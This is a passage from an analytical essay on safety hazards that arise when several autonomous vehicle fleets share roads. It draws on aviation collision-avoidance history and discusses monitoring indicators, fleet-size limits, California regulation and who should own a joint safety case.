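On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German investigators, BFU. TCAS had issued advisories for the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed their advisory while the Tupolev's crew ignored theirs and obeyed the controller, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

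The designers of TCAS assumed that crews would follow its advisories, and the system provided no other procedure. But the investigators found the rules for using it incomplete and partly contradictory, according to Aviation Safety Network's summary. It is therefore hard to say whether the collision counts as an interaction hazard, since the Tupolev's crew had two sources of instructions and no consistent rule for choosing between them.

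TCAS also had a software flaw. It can reverse an advisory during an encounter, for example from "descend" to "climb", but version 7.0 sometimes failed to do so when needed. Espindle and colleagues write that this flaw is believed to have contributed to the collision. European researchers had discovered it through modelling in early 2000, more than two years before the collision. Version 7.1 improved the reversals, but changing equipment shared by thousands of aircraft was slow, and the new version did not become mandatory for large civil aircraft in Europe until December 2015.

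The repair barely changed the average risk ratio, which fell from 9.85% to 9.61% in the American model with one unresponsive crew. Espindle and colleagues therefore also counted the encounters in which the two versions led to different outcomes. With one unresponsive crew, upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 would prevent 187 near-collisions per billion flight hours and cause about 6 that version 7.0 would have prevented.

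They also tested encounters between an aircraft with the old version and one with the new. The risk ratios lay between those for two old systems and those for two new ones, so a gradual upgrade would not create a dangerous period. In the SOTIF example, Company B ran no such test before its update.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a table of penalties. Its designers assign a high penalty to a collision and lower penalties to alerts and reversals. They work backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty of each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, allowing for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is.

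In simulations, ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large airliners, reduced near-collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS 7.1, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports reductions of 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. ACAS X also produces fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS and uses the same coordination messages, so aircraft with either system can fly in the same airspace.

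The evidence included flights as well as simulation. Katz and colleagues describe two rounds of test flights with 279 planned encounters, which the developers used to check and correct the simulator. Ordinary airline pilots then flew with the system for nine months. The test flights were too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs, but they could show whether the simulated aircraft and alerts behaved like real ones. Road trials with two AVs could check a driving simulator in the same way.

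The developers also searched the simulations for failures using adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program varies the encounter to find the most likely ways for the system to fail. Researchers have since applied the method to automated driving. This search can reveal a hazard that random sampling misses, but estimating how often it would occur requires a realistic encounter model.

### What roads lack

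Aviation succeeded under conditions that mostly do not exist on roads:

| | In the air | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance logic | Two compatible designs with published logic | Each company's own software, usually secret |
| Tie-break | A message and a fixed order of choice | No common rule between companies |
| Data on encounters | Radar records of a whole country's traffic | Mostly each company's own recordings |
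| Typical encounter | Two aircraft with room above and below | Several road users with little room |
| Comparison without the system | The same flight with TCAS switched off | A different driver |

Regulation supplies the first two conditions. A February 2025 rule (European Union, 2025) requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry TCAS logic version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) covers the joint system, with collision avoidance operating throughout European airspace, but city streets have no organization equivalent to EUROCONTROL.

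Encounter data are easier to obtain for roads than for aviation. With roadside cameras like those near Nashville, a public authority could build an encounter model without relying on manufacturers. But road encounters would be harder to describe. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004) discusses encounters between several aircraft in one section and only pairs in the rest, and the American encounter model includes only pairs. A road model limited to pairs would leave out cases such as an ambulance behind two waiting AVs.

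AVs also lack a natural baseline for comparison. Pilots can still fly an aircraft with TCAS switched off, but an AV cannot drive without its software. The tester has to substitute a simulated human driver, and the risk ratio then depends on how well that simulated human drives.

Even an imperfect ratio would be useful if the tester calculated it separately for each pairing. In an invented example, pairs of human drivers have 100 near-collisions per million meetings at a narrow gap, mixed pairs of an AV and a human have 5, and pairs of AVs have 1,000 because both wait ten seconds and sometimes start together. At an AV share of 1%, an AV has about 15 near-collisions per million meetings and looks nearly seven times as safe as a human driver. At 30%, with the same software, it has about 304 and is three times as dangerous. The AVs stop being an improvement at a share of about 9.5%.

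A tester who reports only the average at 1% would miss this. A testing body could measure each pairing separately without anyone's source code if companies gave it copies of their software to run against each other. Five companies would need fifteen series of tests, ten between different companies and five between cars of the same make. Each software update by one company would mean repeating five of them.

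## Monitoring, updates and responsibility on a shared road

Paired tests of AVs cover one set of fleets and software versions, and both soon change. A company that relies on the results has to keep checking that they still apply. The safety performance indicators (SPIs) in UL 4600 are designed for this.

### Choosing indicators and thresholds

Staff can act on an SPI only if someone has decided in advance which value should worry them and what they should then do. A robotaxi company might use these, with invented thresholds:

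| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVs that meet seldom come close to colliding | Near misses between AVs | 13 in a week, when the safety case allows for 7 | Investigate, and add no cars until the cause is known |
| Two AVs do not wait for each other for long | Time that each of two AVs blocks the other | 30 seconds | A remote assistant chooses one to go |
| Assistants answer promptly | Cars waiting for an answer | 10 cars | The dispatcher has cars in the affected area pull over |
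| Stopped cars do not close a district | Cars stopped for over two minutes in one square kilometre | 10 cars | Send no more cars there, and call out recovery crews |

The threshold for near misses is a compromise between false alarms and late ones. Suppose the safety case allows 5 near misses per million meetings, and the fleet's cars meet one another 200,000 times a day, which makes about 7 near misses a week. If the company investigates at 17 near misses in a week, chance alone would set off an investigation only about once in 20 years, but the company would take four weeks on average to notice a doubled rate. If it investigates at 13, it would notice the doubling in under two weeks on average, with a false alarm about every nine months. The lower threshold seems clearly better, since an unnecessary investigation every nine months is a small burden.

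A company can measure mutual blocking only if it knows where both cars are going. If the cars belong to two companies, each company knows only that its own car is waiting. Similarly, if two companies each have nine cars stopped in the same square kilometre, neither reaches its trigger of ten stopped cars, although 18 are stopped there.

### One claim, from assumption to response

Take again the invented fleet of 800 cars with 20 assistants, who can answer 1,200 requests an hour. The company wants to keep the load at or below 900. It could keep a claim about power cuts true like this:

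1. Claim: if any one substation fails, every car still gets an answer within about a minute.
2. Assumption: no more than 90 cars are in the area that any one substation supplies.
3. Indicator: the number of cars in each of those areas, counted every minute.
4. Trigger: 80 cars.
5. Response: the dispatcher sends no more cars into the area until the number falls.

The limit of 90 cars in the dark area comes from adding up the fleet's requests. A car in the dark area sends 6 requests per hour of driving, and a car elsewhere sends 0.5. With x cars in the dark area, the fleet sends 6x + 0.5(800 − x) requests an hour, which stays within 900 as long as x is at most 90. The earlier plan allowed 150 cars in a blacked-out area only because the other 650 had parked, whereas here the cars elsewhere keep driving and sending requests.

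The figure of 6 requests an hour needs its own SPI. If the company measures 8 an hour during a small outage, the limit falls to 66 cars.

A cap on density may make people downtown wait longer for a ride at rush hour. The company can raise the cap by hiring more assistants. With 40 assistants and the same proportion of slack, the cap is 254 cars.

An outage may also cover more than one substation's area, so the company needs the queue indicator as a backup. On an ordinary day, a queue of ten cars would almost never form by chance, because only about 7 of the 20 assistants are busy. If the whole city loses power, the queue reaches ten in less than half a minute. If the dispatcher acts after one minute, about 60 cars are standing in the street, compared with about 240 after five minutes. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo suspended its rides about 55 minutes after requests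 began to surge. An automatic trigger could have avoided much of that delay, provided that the cars had somewhere to pull over.

### What to argue again after a change

Suppose the company doubles its fleet to 1,600 cars. On an ordinary day they send 800 requests an hour instead of 400, which uses up most of the 900 that the company allows itself:

| Cars | Assistants | Most cars allowed in one substation's area |
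|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 90 |
| 1,600 | 20 | 18 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 181 |

Without more assistants, the company could double the fleet only by cutting the number of cars in each area by four fifths, which is impractical. It would first have to hire more assistants or redesign the cars to request help less often.

When the company doubles its fleet, meetings between its own cars increase fourfold, because twice as many cars each meet twice as many others. Even if the rate of near misses per meeting stays the same, near misses rise from 7 a week to 28, and the company has to make a new argument that 28 a week is acceptable.

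Expanding the fleet in smaller steps is less helpful for revealing overload, because three months without problems after adding 200 cars is little evidence of how the system will cope with the next blackout. Before each expansion, the company could rehearse a blackout by having parked cars send dummy requests at the rates seen in one and timing the responses.

Companies often install a software update on a few cars first, which is a good way to find faults in a single car but can miss faults in how updated cars interact. If 1% of the cars have the new version and are spread at random, only one in 10,000 meetings within the fleet is between two of them, or 20 a day if the fleet has 200,000 meetings a day. Two updated cars could deadlock at a narrow gap, and the company might not find out until it had updated the whole fleet. Installing the update on all the cars at one depot would produce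 far more of these meetings, but would concentrate the risk in one neighbourhood.

When a second company starts operating AVs in the same area, the first company has to argue again every claim in its safety case that depends on parking spaces, charging bays, road space or the behaviour of other AVs, even though its own cars haven't changed. This could realistically happen in California, where 36 companies have a permit to test AVs with a driver on board and six have a permit to test them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

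### Three layers of responsibility

Some of these changes are outside any one company's control, so somebody else has to watch for them. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, provide a framework for working out who. They divide the causes of failure in complex systems into three layers:

- Technical: the design, its safety analysis, and what users and operators do.
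- Management: the coordination of design, operation and maintenance, including across company boundaries.
- Governance: the laws, standards and other incentives through which authorities express how much risk society accepts.

In each layer, analysts look for causes of complexity, their consequences, controls that limit them, and factors that make matters worse. For automated driving, Burton and colleagues include all traffic, the infrastructure, the emergency services and the responsible authorities in the system being studied.

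They illustrate the framework with the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the technical layer, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, each time discarding its earlier prediction of her path. It then suppressed braking on the assumption that the operator would act, but the operator was looking at a phone. In the management layer, Uber had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly. In the governance layer, Arizona's oversight of testing was ineffective.

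Two sets of rules can also conflict, just as two AVs can have incompatible assumptions. On Britain's smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that vehicles must leave it. The regulations for automated lane-keeping systems did not address these signs and did not require a car to be able to change lanes. Each set of rules might be reasonable alone, but a car that complies with the lane-keeping regulations can be unable to obey a red X.

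Applying the framework to the December power cut shifts attention away from the individual car. At the technical level, each car asked for confirmation as designed. Managers had let the fleet grow without adapting the checks to its new size. Regulators could have asked how many cars might need help at once. The framework organizes such causes well, but Burton and colleagues applied it to the Uber crash after investigators had published their findings, so that example is weak evidence that using it would reveal such causes in advance.

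In a later report, *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) ask which indicators should prompt a regulator to act. SOTIF cannot settle this because, as they point out, it gives no guidance on setting quantitative criteria for the remaining risk. They also distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. A cap of 90 cars makes the fleet robust against a failed substation. A rule that any car pulls over after waiting two minutes for an answer makes the fleet more resilient, because the rule works whatever caused the delay.

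### Who should own the joint claim?

The claim that several fleets are safe together has four plausible owners:

| Possible owner | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the driving software | How each of its AVs behaves | Control over other makers' software |
| Fleet operator | The number of cars, their dispatch and the assistants | Any say over other fleets |
| Road authority | Kerbs, signals and road closures | Knowledge of the software, and often the power to refuse entry |
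| Regulator | Permits, access to evidence and limits on fleets | Daily control of the streets |

The operator is the natural owner of a claim about one fleet, and at Waymo the operator is also the maker. A claim about two fleets needs an owner with authority over both, so the owner must be either the road authority or the regulator. The regulator has stronger powers, but if it wrote the safety case, there would be no independent body to judge it. It makes more sense for the road authority to write the case and the regulator to review it.

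### What the law requires

The UN regulation of June 2026 makes the manufacturer responsible for the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service, and authorities approve one type of vehicle or driving system at a time. None of these three duties by itself requires evidence about a whole city's fleet or about other companies' AVs. The regulation binds only the countries that apply it.

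Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to a claim about traffic. It requires ministers to publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorized AVs are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with AVs than without them. The second aim covers all traffic, including any hazards between AVs. But the Act leaves the details of what evidence is needed to later rules, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

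In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require a safety comparison for autonomous trucks, but the comparison would not involve other AVs. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

California already has binding rules for fleets on its roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced them on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must submit a description of its safety case before it can deploy AVs. The legal test is whether the driving system poses an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The phrase "exacerbating injury" could cover interaction hazards, such as an AV blocking an ambulance while the patient's condition worsens.

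The rules mention fleets but require little evidence about them. Under the definitions in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7*, the description "may include" the expected fleet size and the types of interaction with other road users. It must include remote assistance response times and how the company tests its incident plans, but a company could meet the response-time requirement with figures from an ordinary day.

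The rules also do not cover the changes that matter most for interaction. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* lists seven changes that need approval and an updated safety case, including a new area, a new type of road, different hours and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. It omits a larger fleet, new software as such, and the arrival of another company. Deployment permits also do not expire, so a fleet could grow tenfold in its approved area without a new review. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that companies must refine throughout the system's life, but a company that refines its safety case after doubling its fleet does not automatically have to submit the updated version.

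California companies must report "vehicle immobilizations" every quarter. For commercial fleets, the reports include times and coordinates, so the DMV could work out how many cars were stuck in one place at once, even across companies. However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it. In the December power cut, nearly all the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so companies could leave those stops out of their reports.

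California's emergency powers are stronger. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This should keep robotaxis away from most fires. It may achieve little in gridlock, because boxed-in cars cannot leave. The order could also create an interaction hazard if several companies send all their cars out through the same two streets.

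The DMV can also reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area, which would give legal force to the density cap in the worked example. It has shown that it will restrict a large operator. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and that Waymo also paused freeway rides in all its other markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. This was not an interaction hazard, because a single car can enter a construction zone with no other AV nearby. The DMV has yet to show how it would treat a danger that two companies create together.

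Responsibility is also divided within the state. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission issues separate permits for carrying passengers, and the DMV's rules do not change the commission's requirements. Cities receive a notice of the roads, days and hours on which a company will operate, but the company does not have to include the number of cars, which a city would need to know to plan for a blackout.

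### San Francisco's letter and Waymo's reply

In July 2026, after robotaxis became stranded among the Independence Day crowds, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary, arguing that California's rules do not adequately address how AVs operate during major incidents. ABC7 reports that he asked for a working override, proof that AVs can handle large incidents, and more transparency before, during and after major events. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) gives his principle as "prove it before you deploy it". He did not ask for a complete ban on AVs at major events.

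Overrides let police officers and firefighters move a stranded car. Lurie wrote that they had reportedly not worked as designed on 4 July. The state's rule on overrides begins with "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system", so it does not itself require one. Even when an override works perfectly, an officer can move only one car at a time. If each car takes three minutes, an officer needs an hour and a half to clear 30 of them, and officers have other duties during a fireworks show.

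The request for proof matters more for interaction hazards, because a company cannot meet it with evidence about a single car. It would have to simulate or rehearse an event with its whole fleet, including crowds, lost phone service and slow answers from assistants. The state would also have to set a pass mark, such as a maximum number of stationary cars in one district.

Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl, and would keep working with city agencies on what it had learned. Those events are evidence that the fleet can cope with crowds, but they are not enough to satisfy a request for proof when a similar event has just gone badly. Waymo would also need to explain what was different on 4 July and how it will recognize those conditions next time. The statement, as Barmann quotes it, does not mention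 the override.

### A public safety case or a duty to share?

If a city's road authority held a safety case for all the AV traffic on its streets, it could add up the stopped cars across fleets, avoid counting the same parking spaces for more than one fleet, and notice when two companies' evacuation plans use the same street. But unlike EUROCONTROL, which holds a joint case for collision avoidance in the air, the city would have to account for each company's private software and every update to it.

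The burden would be considerable. The DMV asks companies to describe their evidence instead of submitting it all, partly because the full material may be "highly technical and voluminous". A city would have even more trouble reading it, since few cities employ people who could. Companies might also do less checking of their own once a public body had taken charge of the joint claim.

The alternative is to make each company share its data and its assumptions about other vehicles. This costs much less and could begin sooner. One company could learn that another's AVs follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead, or wait ten seconds before going through a narrow gap. But sharing does not ensure that anybody combines the figures. In the blackout example, both companies could publish their parking plans and still leave the city 150 spaces short if nobody added them up.

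Companies may also resist, and a proposal by Arizona lawmakers to make them report near misses failed to advance, according to Maxwell. Maxwell also reports that Los Angeles officials back penalties for robotaxis that block traffic. Penalties give each company a reason to prevent its own blockages, but they are harder to apply when two companies' AVs are waiting for each other, because each company can truthfully say that the other's AV was in the way.

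Companies have a stronger case for keeping some data secret than other data. Anyone with a camera can observe a car's following distance, so publishing it reveals little. But a live count of a company's cars in each district would show rivals where its customers are. Companies could send those counts only to the road authority, which would tell each company only whether an area was full.

Limits on fleet size raise a competition problem. In the United States, rival companies that agree to run fewer cars risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do it for safety, so a public body has to set any joint limit and decide how to divide it. If that body allows 90 cars in an area and allots them by current fleet size, a newcomer gets none and the safety rule gives the established company a monopoly. Reserving some places for newcomers would avoid this, but riders would have fewer cars to choose from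 while those places were unfilled.

A narrow public case, combined with a duty on companies to share their figures, seems the best of these options. The road authority would use these figures to argue only about what the fleets have in common, such as parking spaces, emergency routes and the number of cars in one district, so it would not need to assess how each AV drives. The regulator could then allow a larger fleet only if the authority agreed that the streets had room for it.
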